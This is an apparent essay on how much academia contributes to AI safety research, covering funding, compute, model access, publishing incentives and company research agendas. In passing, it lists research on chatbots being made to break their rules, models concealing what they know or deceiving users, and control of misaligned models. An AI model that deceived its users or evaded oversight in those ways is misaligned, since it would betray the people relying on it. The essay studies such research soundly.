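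Buck also used Leech's own evidence against him. To check his model, Leech had listed nine relevant academic contributions from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning (working out what someone wants from how they behave) and training on inputs designed to fool a model. He had then named two pieces of work that the dedicated community produced in 2019 alone and said that both seemed more significant than anything on the list. Leech answered that he had come across the nine by chance, and that if someone with his shallow knowledge of AI could name so many, there were probably many more. This supports his case on the number of contributions but doesn't address their importance.

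Vojta Kovařík, who had commented on a draft, was unsure how much it matters that a researcher doesn't know why a topic is important. It might reduce the useful work by 10%, or by 98%. In the example, academia would be worth 907 dedicated researchers at the lower discount and 20 at the higher one, which is eight times the dedicated community or less than a fifth of it. He concluded that if the loss is large, persuading academics to choose their research with the danger in mind would bring huge gains.

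Leech counted experienced supervisors among academia's advantages, because the dedicated safety community had too few people able to train newcomers. Buck doubted that these supervisors would help much, because his impression was that most academics supervising safety research did not have very smart thoughts about long-term alignment. Leech replied that they disagreed about how well general research skill transfers to alignment, and that he had assumed it transfers fairly well. Both may be partly right, since a supervisor can teach someone to design an experiment without knowing which experiments matter.

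A commenter who was introducing AI into hospital radiology clinics gave a reason for a steep discount. Research on explaining AI systems had grown rapidly, but he believed that more than 90% of it did very little to help people understand how models work, and that much of it aimed to increase users' trust. Estimating the overlap from the number of papers on transparency would therefore mean counting a lot of work that doesn't help. Leech agreed that researchers often confuse trust with trustworthiness, and said that he tended to ignore such work.

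Other replies questioned whether the calculation measures the right thing. One commenter worried that most mainstream research advances capabilities at least as much as safety. Another pointed out that some parts of the problem are complements. If safe AI requires both robustness and alignment, a thousand extra robustness researchers cannot make up for a lack of people working on alignment. This is a serious objection to counting all researchers together, and the paper counts support it, since few conference safety papers are about the most feared dangers. Leech replied that he had not meant to deny the need for direct work.

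### Does the correction change anything?

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed with Leech's central point but said it applies to most problems, since any cause looks less neglected once one counts researchers in adjacent fields. Another commenter said it would be odd to call animal welfare well served because a huge number of academics study animals, even though some of their findings bear on which animals can suffer.

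This spillover affects a choice between causes only if it is larger for some causes than for others. Todd thought the correction was largest for fields that look tiny, so it might make AI safety less attractive compared with climate change, though perhaps not compared with other very small fields. 80,000 Hours allows for indirect effort when it assesses tractability, so anyone who follows that method and also adds academics to the headcount would be making the same correction twice.

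Leech conceded that a uniform correction would not change the ranking of causes, and he had never claimed that AI safety should lose its priority. He argued that the absolute number still matters to people inside the field, who need to know whether "a giant wave of thousands of smart people" is coming. If it is, a newcomer may do better to work on something those people will overlook. He later summed up his post as "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That seems fair for the modest claim that academia contributes something, but his claim that its contribution was at least of the same order as the dedicated community's depends on the numbers.

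### Did academia come to dwarf the dedicated community?

Leech expected the growth to come from ordinary academic motives, such as prestige and the habit of following leading researchers, and from companies' need for systems that behave as intended. The junior academics he met were already much keener on alignment than the senior ones. One sceptic thought it plausible that industry would take up the subject but academia never would.

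Three years later, after public interest in AI had surged, a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam made a similar forecast in *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*. The student reasoned that most people who decide to research AI safety would come from academia, because most research happens there, and that new funders would back academic research because it is the normal thing to do. The evidence from Amsterdam was slight. One faculty member was planning a course that would include the supervision of advanced AI, and four others were beginning to read about existential risk.

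The post recommended turning the best ideas from web forums into papers, since academics mostly read papers. It also advised grantmakers to consider funding work unlike anything universities would produce. A doctorate might become more worthwhile because an academic career in alignment was now easier, or less worthwhile because academic-style research would no longer be neglected.

Commenters on the Amsterdam post predicted what the newcomers would study. One expected work on stopping chatbots from explaining how to make bombs, on protecting the privacy of training data, and on applying traditional hazard analysis to machines with AI components. He did not expect funding for aligning a fully autonomous agent with the interests of all humanity. Another expected plenty of work on robustness and on the internal workings of models. A third thought nearly all of the newcomers' research would miss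 the most dangerous problems, but that 0.05% of it might prove critical because academia is so large.

Paper counts support the forecast of growth. The number of safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* increased about fifteenfold from 2022 to 2025, while McAleese's technical headcount only doubled. Researchers at the listed organisations may have become more productive, and the classifier may have relabelled old topics as safety, but neither seems likely to explain so wide a gap. By 2026 the great majority of these papers had no visible tie to a safety organisation. Some of their authors work for companies, but the leading AI companies contribute to only a small share of the papers, so the sceptic's prediction has not come true at these conferences. McAleese also suspected that academia had grown faster than new organisations tied to effective altruism, but he gave no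 count.

The commenters were also largely right about the topics, since work of the kinds they foresaw dominates the conference papers. Academia and other outsiders therefore appear to publish far more safety papers at the main conferences than the dedicated community does. But Leech's prediction was about contribution, and the dispute over the discount has not advanced since 2020. He had asked critics to replace his headcount with any measure of progress on the real problem, and paper counts are not such a measure because they rise whether or not the work is useful.

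## What do academic careers and publishing reward?

Universities also count papers when deciding whom to hire and promote, so anyone who wants an academic career has to consider how many papers a topic will yield, and how soon, as well as whether it matters.

### How a topic gets chosen

Admissions limit what doctoral students can research. Computer science professors tend to admit applicants who fit their own projects, and judge them by grades, references and, increasingly, published papers. A student who wants to study AI safety needs a willing supervisor, and few professors were willing when most academics thought the subject fringe. In the publication Transformer, Naomi Saphra, who studies the internal workings of models at Harvard, compared the old attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to convert them to a religion. She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says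 academia has no shortage of students.

Supervisors respond to this demand because their careers depend on their students publishing. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described how the demand had pushed some academics who study language models towards mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a model. "Students need advisors," they wrote. "Funders need grant recipients." A whole laboratory can move into a safety topic this way without anyone in it deciding that the topic is the most important.

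The finished paper then goes to a conference, where unpaid reviewers judge whether the work is new, correct and significant. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR had 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and 76,139 reviews, or about four per paper. A reviewer can see fairly quickly that a method beats earlier ones on a standard test, but it is much harder to tell whether a way of controlling today's models would still work on a model that was trying to deceive its users. Research on dangers that don't exist yet therefore starts at a disadvantage compared with research on current ones, such as a paper showing that a chatbot will explain how to make a bomb.

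Hiring committees look at the number of papers a candidate has at the main conferences, citations, and letters from senior researchers. Citations probably help safety researchers, since ETO found that safety articles are cited more than the average AI article. The need for letters may put them at a disadvantage, because a young field has few senior professors to write them. A candidate who has spent three years on one hard problem and produced only one paper will look weak in any field.

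American universities usually decide after about six years whether to give a professor tenure, a permanent post, based on publications, grants and recommendation letters. A tenured professor can spend years on a question that may lead nowhere. The professor's laboratory has less freedom to do so, because students do much of the work in a computer science laboratory, and they can't take that risk when they will soon be looking for jobs.

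Grant panels score proposals for originality and feasibility, but the evidence is mixed on whether they favor original work. Liu and colleagues cite two studies, neither of them about AI safety. In a 2016 experiment that assigned evaluators to proposals at random, highly novel proposals got lower scores. In a 2026 study of 139 Austrian proposals, human evaluators were more likely to select the ones that people had rated as novel.

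Philanthropists can bypass such panels, but universities might spend money earmarked for safety on other work. In *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a debate on a web forum for effective altruists, a commenter named Steven suspected that if a donor endowed a professorship in the safety of human-level AI, the university would fund whatever its professors were already doing and describe it as safety work in the press release. He thought a grant for a named professor's project was less risky, because the donor could judge the project on its merits.

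### Rewarding what can be measured

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides time between two tasks. Let *p* be the hours a researcher spends on work that soon yields papers, and *s* the hours spent on work that makes AI safer but that no committee can measure. The researcher chooses *p* and *s* to maximise

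*a* × *p* + *b* × *s* − *C*(*p* + *s*)

where *a* and *b* are the rewards for an hour of each task, and *C* is the cost of the effort, which depends only on the total. An extra hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, so every hour goes to the task with the higher reward. If nobody can measure *s*, then *b* is zero, and even a small reward for papers reduces the safety work to nothing. When the two tasks are less interchangeable, the researcher still does some of both, but a higher *a* draws effort away from *s*.

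An employer who wants both tasks done may therefore do best to reward the measurable one less, or even to pay a fixed salary. This works only if the worker finds the job satisfying enough to do it without a bonus. Tenure comes close to this arrangement, but professors get it only after a decade or so of being rewarded for papers.

Under the same model, some researchers will do safety work despite these rewards. A researcher who fears a catastrophe values an hour of safety work even if no committee rewards it, so for her *b* is above zero. She will do the work if she cares about it more than another paper. A field that relies on such people can be very committed, but it will probably stay small.

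Rewards can shape a field even if nobody changes their behaviour to win them. Liu and colleagues cite 2016 research by Smaldino and McElreath on how weak methods can spread without deliberate misconduct. If the people who publish most get the jobs, they also train the next generation, which learns their methods.

### Three months or ten

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a doctoral student can spend three months on a benchmark paper, which offers a new standard test for comparing models, or ten months on a safety project. The benchmark paper has a 30% chance of being accepted by a conference, and the safety project has a 20% chance.

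| | Benchmark paper | Safety project |
|---|---|---|
| Months of work | 3 | 10 |
| Chance of acceptance | 30% | 20% |
| Attempts in 30 months | 10 | 3 |
| Expected accepted papers | 3 | 0.6 |
| Chance of at least one acceptance | 97% | 49% |

She would get five times as many papers accepted if she worked on benchmarks, so a hiring committee would have to value one safety paper as highly as five benchmark papers to remove her reason to prefer them. Researchers usually resubmit rejected papers to another conference, which narrows the gap a little. But even if every paper were eventually accepted and resubmitting took no time, she would have ten benchmark papers or three safety papers. Committees sometimes prefer one celebrated paper to several ordinary ones, but she can't know in advance that hers will be celebrated.

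Suppose that conferences begin to accept more safety papers, and the ten-month project's chance rises to 30%. She can then expect 0.9 accepted papers in 30 months. Even guaranteed acceptance would give her only three, the same number as the benchmarks, so no realistic rise in the acceptance rate would make up for the extra seven months each project takes.

Greater acceptance of safety research also helps short safety papers. If a three-month safety benchmark now has a 40% chance of being accepted, the student can publish an average of four papers in 30 months by working on benchmarks, more than with any other option. The student therefore moves from capabilities research to safety research but still doesn't do the ten-month project.

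The example assumes that the valuable safety work is slow, but some of it isn't, and some capabilities research takes years. The penalty in these numbers applies to slow and risky research of any kind, so it hurts safety only to the extent that safety needs more of that research than other subjects do.

### Evidence from two neighbouring fields

There is little direct evidence about academic safety researchers, and the closest studies concern other kinds of work. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 researchers between March and August 2025. These researchers use AI to help people such as subsistence farmers or families at risk of eviction, usually with a charity, hospital or public agency. Most worked at universities in rich countries. The team sought experienced researchers with successful collaborations,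 so it will have heard little from those who gave up.

One interviewee said that a doctoral student on one of these projects might spend months on engineering with no clear route to a paper, while peers could publish about three papers a year. Another described having to "smuggle" such work into ordinary AI conferences early on, by writing a paper about a new method and adding the real project as an application. This took a lot of effort on improvements to the method that were not very useful. One of the study's four authors had included trivial hardness theorems, which are proofs that a problem is too difficult for a computer to solve efficiently, to satisfy traditionally minded reviewers.

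A few recollections can't show how common this is, but they do describe researchers spending time on what reviewers reward instead of what they thought useful, much as Holmström and Milgrom would predict. The parallel with safety is partial. Social-impact projects are slow largely because someone has to build a system that a partner can use, and much safety research needs no partner. The parallel is closest for safety research that requires heavy engineering or studying how people use a product over a long period.

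AI security is closer to safety, because it includes attacks on language models. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) sorted the works cited in 16 overview papers by hand and found 644 that attack AI systems and 518 that defend them. Zhang argues that attacks are easier to publish because an attack only has to break one model once, while reviewers expect a defence to hold against many attacks on many models without making the system worse.

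The overall ratio of 1.24 attack papers to each defence paper depends a lot on which topics happened to have an overview. One overview, on the evaluation of a particular class of attack, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on mathematical guarantees of robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Adding up the 16 lists without removing duplicates gives a ratio of 1.4. Leaving out the first overview lowers this to 1.1, and leaving out the second instead raises it to 1.9.

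Attack papers outnumber defence papers by about 2:1 to 3.5:1 at the four leading security conferences, and by more than 4:1 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. But at the three main machine-learning conferences, defence papers slightly outnumber attack papers. If attacks are easier to publish, the advantage seems to depend on the habits of each research community.

Zhang counted only works that the overviews cite, so the study doesn't show how many defence papers reviewers rejected. Companies also tend to keep their defences secret, so fewer defences would be published even if people worked equally hard on attacks and defences. Zhang warns that the sample may not capture safety and alignment research. The study supports the narrower claim that reviewers can ask for much stronger proof of one useful kind of work than of another.

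### When reviewers adapt too

Reviewers have incentives too. Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviewing, and that ICML has condemned the practice. Liu and colleagues modeled mathematically what might happen as authors and reviewers adjust to each other. In their model, authors write either acceptance-oriented papers, designed to please reviewers, or exploratory ones. Reviewers either check a paper carefully or rely on superficial signs of quality.

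In the illustrative version, an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. Producing an acceptance-oriented paper subtracts 0.1, and producing an exploratory one subtracts 0.2. The table shows each author's expected gain, which is the chance of acceptance minus 0.1 or 0.2.

| | Careful review | Superficial review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented paper | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory paper | 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |

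Authors do better writing papers aimed at acceptance once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. Such papers add to reviewers' workload, and once more than half of authors write them, reviewers do better with superficial checks. The community can therefore settle into one of two stable patterns. In one, authors explore and reviewers check their work. In the other, no one gains by changing first, so authors keep writing for acceptance and reviewers keep skimming.

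Both patterns produce the same number of accepted papers. If an acceptance-oriented paper has 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the second pattern loses 40% of the value, but publication figures don't show the loss. This result depends on the assumed values, and the model's ranking of the two patterns reverses if acceptance-oriented papers are assumed to be worth more.

Paying reviewers for careful work can move the community back to the better pattern. The payments can eventually stop, but if they stop too early, the old habits return. Better reviewing may not be enough. When an author can write two acceptance-oriented papers in the time that one exploratory paper takes, the two together bring in 0.70, compared with 0.45 for the exploratory paper, even if every reviewer is careful. The student with the three-month benchmark has the same incentive to choose the quicker papers.

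None of this is specific to safety, and safety papers could be of either type. A routine demonstration that a slightly reworded request gets past a chatbot's rules is close to the acceptance-oriented type, while a long study of whether AI models deceive their users is exploratory. The model of publishing also uses invented numbers, so it can show only that such a trap is possible.

### What researchers say they want

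Most AI researchers say in surveys that they want more safety research. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. Its latest survey went out in December 2024, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presented the results in September 2026. In that survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. DailyAI reported a figure of about 70% for the 2023 survey.

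The invitations went to 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of six venues, including the three main conferences. Only about one in ten replied, and those who care about safety may have been more likely to do so. Even if they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true figure would still be about 56%.

Very few papers at the main conferences in 2023 were about safety in the narrow sense, so most respondents must have been asking for more research of a kind they did not do themselves. A researcher can, without contradiction, want the field to grow and hope that others will do the work. Changing topic is much harder than ticking a box on a survey, since it can mean losing a year's worth of papers. Safety's share of conference papers has also grown, in line with the survey answers.

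Respondents may also have been thinking of safety in the broad sense. Portfolio reports that 83% thought the easier spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a separate survey in which only 3% named out-of-control AI as their greatest worry, compared with 11% who named malicious use.

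But people can take a danger seriously without ranking it first. The median respondent in the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Support for more safety research seems genuine, but it is weaker evidence that people support research on the most feared dangers.

### Shut out, or steered?

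People who want more safety research disagree about how academic incentives affect it. Simon, another commenter in *The role of academia in AI Safety*, argued that the need to publish makes academics study current systems and choose problems they can finish quickly, so they never get to the central difficulties. He expected the same person to make much more progress outside academia.

The post that began the debate took the opposite view, arguing that writing papers forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems and that safety research had suffered from too little of this. Its author conceded to Simon that academics would sometimes pursue the measure instead of the goal, but thought a little of that was better than having no way to measure progress. A third participant wanted the safety community to produce its own version of ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that helped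 launch modern machine learning, and leave the solutions to academics.

Steven doubted that academics would be the ones to solve a well-defined problem. He said that mechanistic interpretability had been well defined for at least two years, and that people at companies had made a disproportionate share of the progress. Someone replied that SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions, came from universities. Both examples are fair, but we can't learn much from them about problems that nobody has managed to define.

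The number of conference papers on safety has grown since 2022, while the rules for hiring and promotion have changed much less. This makes it hard to maintain that universities shut safety out, though the claim was plausible when hardly any papers were about it. Simon could reply that most of the new papers are not the kind he meant, and the small number on control, deception and dangerous capabilities gives him some support. But he would then be conceding that incentives now draw people into safety, and his remaining complaint would be about which parts of the field they work in.

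Benchmarks offer some evidence that incentives steer researchers towards work that is quick and measurable. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 publications on the flaws of AI tests. They cite a survey of safety benchmarks in which about 46% came out in 2023, and another 15 datasets in the first two months of 2024. They also cite research showing that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general abilities. A company could therefore improve its safety score by building a more capable model, and a researcher could publish safety work that doesn't make AI safer.

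Another, more innocent explanation for the surge is that chatbots had just reached millions of people and needed to be tested. A good benchmark can also save other researchers months of work. The growth would be worrying mainly if slower research had stalled, but counts of published papers don't show which projects people considered and dropped.

On balance, the evidence suggests that academia steers researchers' work rather than excluding it, but that evidence relies heavily on paper counts, analogies with other fields and statements by a few academics. Researchers also respond to influences besides reviewers and hiring committees. David Krueger told the publication Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models, and that some of them feel work done without access to those models is less relevant.

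## Do universities lack the money, computing power and model access that safety research needs?

Companies control nearly all the most advanced models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) notes that industry produced almost 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks them, identified none from academia. Whether this keeps universities out of safety research depends on how much of that research needs the most advanced models, and on what outsiders can borrow or buy.

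### Four GPUs

The best-known figures on academic computing power come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). It surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024 about their GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. These figures are rough, because the team recruited respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, and about 60% were doctoral students.

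The 85% also sounds worse than it is, because a university that sensibly bought its own machines could leave its researchers with no cloud budget. A machine with eight A100s, which are popular high-end GPUs, cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. The researchers' dissatisfaction is better evidence of a shortage. Two thirds rated their university's computing at three out of five or lower, and one reported waits of two to three days for GPUs. An earlier survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), found that 57.4% of participants had been unable to run experiments because they lacked computing power.

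*Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) gives an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users. At that ratio, only about one user in eleven can run a four-GPU job at any moment, which is why queues form.

Newer data are similar. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on large general-purpose models that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, though this figure includes company papers and is probably too low. Where the team could compare a paper with its author's own account, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than they reported, often for experiments left out of the paper.

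*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extends the figures to 2025 for three leading conferences on language technology. Among papers that gave enough detail, the median set-up could in theory perform 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 and 1,248 trillion in 2025, the equivalent of four A100 chips. It rose nearly fourteenfold mostly because researchers got newer chips and somewhat more of them.

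Computing power at the frontier grew much faster. Allen and Taufer estimate that the computation used to train notable models doubles about every five months, which means twelve doublings in five years, or a roughly 4,000-fold increase. Their figure measures the total amount of calculation, while the earlier one measures the speed of the chips, but longer training runs could not account for a gap this wide.

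Four GPUs can still train a small language model from scratch. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that define a model), would take four A100 GPUs 41 days with default settings and 18 days with the best settings the team found. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has about 175 billion parameters.

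### What each kind of safety research needs

Most safety researchers study, attack or modify models that others have trained, rather than training large models from scratch. Many use open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with enough GPUs can examine how the models work internally. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models more than any others.

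| What the researcher needs | Examples of safety research |
|---|---|
| The internals of a frontier model | Finding out whether the most capable model conceals what it knows; testing a model at several points during its training |
| Paid access to a frontier model | Getting a chatbot to break its rules; measuring dangerous capabilities; using a weaker model to check a stronger one's work |
| A small or open-weight model | Developing interpretability methods; removing dangerous knowledge; building a deliberately deceptive model to study |
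| No large model | Mathematical theories of agency; methods for proving that a system is safe |
| A company's records | Studying emotional dependence on chatbots, or failures in everyday use |

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) says that interpretability suits universities particularly well. Researchers can improve its methods without the largest models, and the results make good papers. This may help explain why it is such a large part of the conference literature. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a much bigger one, and some dangerous behaviour might appear only in models more capable than any that exist today. Academics can therefore develop new methods, but often only a company can test whether they work on the most capable models, where it matters most.

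Researchers who pay for access may be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, and the company may change the model before anyone can repeat the experiment. These problems make some results less certain, but they don't prevent the research.

More computing power would not give universities access to company records. Strauss and colleagues list what only the companies have: logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust a model's behaviour, and internal test results. This is probably the clearest case of outsiders being denied access. The records matter more for studying harm that is already happening than for studying the catastrophes that safety research in the narrow sense focuses on, though records of how a model misbehaved in use would help with both.

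### Winning access without being able to use it

Companies subsidize some access for researchers. Anthropic, for example, announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups. But a researcher who gets a seat may still need their university's permission to use it. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) calls this gap between receiving access and being allowed to use it the "authorization gap". Her study covers academic science in general, not safety research specifically.

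Lavinda had won a workspace with 25 seats from an AI provider. She asked whether supervised students could use it with scientific literature and public data, and what approval this would need. The university's policy required staff to contact information technology services before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Vendor management would then send the request for validation.

An automated system issued a ticket, but she had received no substantive reply eighteen days later, or by the time she published. In the meantime, the provider could count the workspace as awarded. The policy listed where to send a request, but the documents she reviewed didn't identify who could approve it or give any criteria, deadline or route of appeal.

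Eighteen days is not long by the standards of university purchasing, and one case, told by the person who was waiting, can't show how common such delays are. Lavinda also examined the public terms of ten access programmes as of 19 September 2026, and had AI models classify them in two separate passes. She expected many hidden requirements on universities but found only three. Nine programmes specified who could apply, but six didn't specify how long access would last.

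In eight or nine of the ten programmes, depending on the pass, the terms did not establish a direct path from award to intended use. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes every programme whose terms were merely unclear. Only one programme was a definite mismatch, and only in one pass, and the two passes agreed on just five programmes. The more useful finding is that seven programmes reported no measure of use or results, so their published figures don't show how many of the seats and credits led to any research.

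### Grants and shared computers

Researchers who need computing time can also apply for public machines. The US government's National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource began as a pilot and supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version, according to Allen and Taufer. An older NSF scheme, ACCESS, allocates time on research computers, but its funding award ends in 2027. Neither is reserved for safety research, and most users are at well-resourced universities. Researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users of these national resources from 2014 to 2023.

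Researchers who have computing time still need money to pay students, and ordinary grants have become harder to win. In the 2025 financial year the NSF made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%, although its total funding held steady. Even so, research spending by computing departments at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in a single year, while spending near the bottom barely changed. Safety researchers at famous and regional universities may therefore face very different shortages.

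A few programmes fund safety research specifically. In 2023 the NSF, Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million grant programme for research on systems that stay safe in unexpected situations. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute opened its £15 million Alignment Project, which offered grants of up to £1 million and computing time. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic were among its backers, so academics can receive company support through a government programme. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which aims for mathematical guarantees that a system's risk is below a set level.

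These sums are large for a university laboratory but small for an AI company. Delaney and colleagues say that training one of the leading companies' models takes tens of millions of dollars' worth of computation, so the whole NSF programme might have paid for one. The same money could pay for a great many doctoral students, which is a better use of it if the research needs ideas more than a new model.

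Chip makers also offer help. Nvidia pledged computing resources to UK universities in October 2026, which would be useful to a researcher waiting three days for a GPU. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in training researchers on its products, since it already makes all ten of the GPU types that appear most often in the papers Hao and colleagues studied.

### What companies study, and what they leave

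Universities need to match AI companies' resources only on questions that the companies won't answer themselves. To identify these questions, Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
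| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models, built for study | 1 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control of models that might be misaligned | 0 |

They then asked how each topic would benefit a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback helps with all three, because it makes a chatbot less offensive, less likely to produce output that regulators may prohibit, and far more helpful to customers. A company has much less to gain from deliberately building a deceptive model, which might alarm the public and encourage regulation. A company that can be shown to know how its products could go wrong may also be more likely to lose a negligence case.

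On this basis they named three topics that companies would probably continue not to study: deliberately misaligned models, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design. They suggested that progress on these might be slow without work or money from governments, philanthropists or academics. They did not list control, although it had no papers either.

Some of the zeros come from the search method. The search counted only papers that appeared on a company's website or had a first author at the company, and it relied partly on words in titles. It therefore missed Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for how AI systems cooperate. The count also leaves out unpublished work, and companies have legitimate reasons not to publish some of it, such as the risk that a paper explaining how a model resists attacks could help attackers.

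The map is now old, but Strauss and colleagues, whose data run to March 2025, also found that companies concentrated on alignment and testing before release. They argue that companies have good reason not to study the effects of products already on sale too closely, because bad news could put off customers or attract regulators. They infer this from companies' incentives, and the small number of papers on the subject is consistent with it but doesn't prove it. University researchers also wrote few papers on these effects, though they had no products to protect. They wrote few because they lacked data, which is also part of the reason such papers are needed.

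Companies have strong reasons to carry out safety evaluations, but even these need outsiders. A company that designs its own test can make it easy to pass, and a company that hires a tester may prefer a lenient one. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that governments and philanthropists pay for evaluations regardless of how much the companies do.

### Company money and company permission

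The obvious way for academics to get the missing data is to work with a company. But according to Strauss and colleagues, such partnerships typically give academics tightly limited access and require the company's approval before they publish. Unflattering results may therefore never appear, leaving readers with only the studies the company was happy to release.

Sharing data and code doesn't fully solve this problem. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that a company can apply open science practices selectively, and so appear unbiased while keeping considerable influence over the findings. A study can be reproducible even if the company chose the question and which data to provide.

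Company money is common in universities. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Abdalla and Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the computer science professors it examined had at some point worked for a big technology company or taken money from one. Among papers whose type of funder Hao and colleagues could identify, about 29% had corporate funding, 85% had government funding and 10% had foundation funding. Only about 15% of papers gave this information, so the true shares could be quite different.

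*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that AI papers funded by big technology companies are cited more, and that their own citations are more insular and more biased towards recent work. This doesn't show that the funding caused these differences, since companies may choose to fund researchers who already work on fashionable topics.

Readers can allow for a conflict of interest only if someone discloses it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* notes that most scientists know they should declare payments and shares but disagree over whether past funding, special access to data or collaboration also counts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticises an article calling for evidence-based AI policy because, it says, the article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies.

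Some academics go further and join a company. The Anthropic Institute, set up by the AI company Anthropic, hired professors in March 2026. Such a move can give a scholar access that outsiders lack. The tie is at least visible to readers, because papers name an author's employer but may not mention an old grant. But the company then pays the scholar and has an interest in the findings. The university may also lose a supervisor, and safety research already had few. Whether the public gains depends largely on whether the professors can publish conclusions that embarrass the company.

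### What academics contribute with less

Chen and colleagues found only a weak connection between a paper's computing power and its citations. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most computing power accounted for 84–90% of the total power but only 27–32% of the citations. After adjusting for topic, year and other differences, papers with ten times as much computing power ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations on average.

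This is encouraging for academics with four GPUs, but it covers only finished and published projects. It would miss an experiment that a student abandoned for lack of computing power. Only 38.5% of the papers reported enough detail to be measured, and the results don't show how much computing power a safety project needs.

Academic and company teams also seem to be good at different things. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Company teams were more likely to write highly cited papers, and in 2022 they produced 25 of the leading models in the study's data, compared with 2 from academic teams. Academic papers were more novel, even after the study controlled for field, team size and the authors' seniority.

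A paper counts as novel here if it cites an unusual combination of earlier work. One of the most novel papers applied a statistical method to chest X-rays, which is unusual but not necessarily important. The papers also predate ChatGPT. Still, the result fits the view that academics explore problems companies do not yet value. Delaney and colleagues' three neglected topics are such problems.

In Liang and colleagues' data, work by mixed teams from industry and academia was highly cited but less novel than work by purely academic teams, so collaboration doesn't automatically combine the strengths of both. Such teams are also fairly rare. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found 1,919 joint papers among 20,549 at two general AI conferences between 2010 and 2023, or about 9%. Academics led most of the joint papers.

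Chesterman and Loy (*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) conclude that universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier and instead judge the quality of research, keep knowledge open to checking and act as a counterweight to private interests. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of the value of such work. They report that researchers at first credited the success of CLIP, an influential image model from 2021, to its training objective, and that it took three years for more controlled experiments to show that the objective deserved less credit.

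Chesterman and Loy recommend that universities act as judges, a role that depends heavily on access to the evidence. Yet they themselves complain that universities struggle to examine or reproduce proprietary models.

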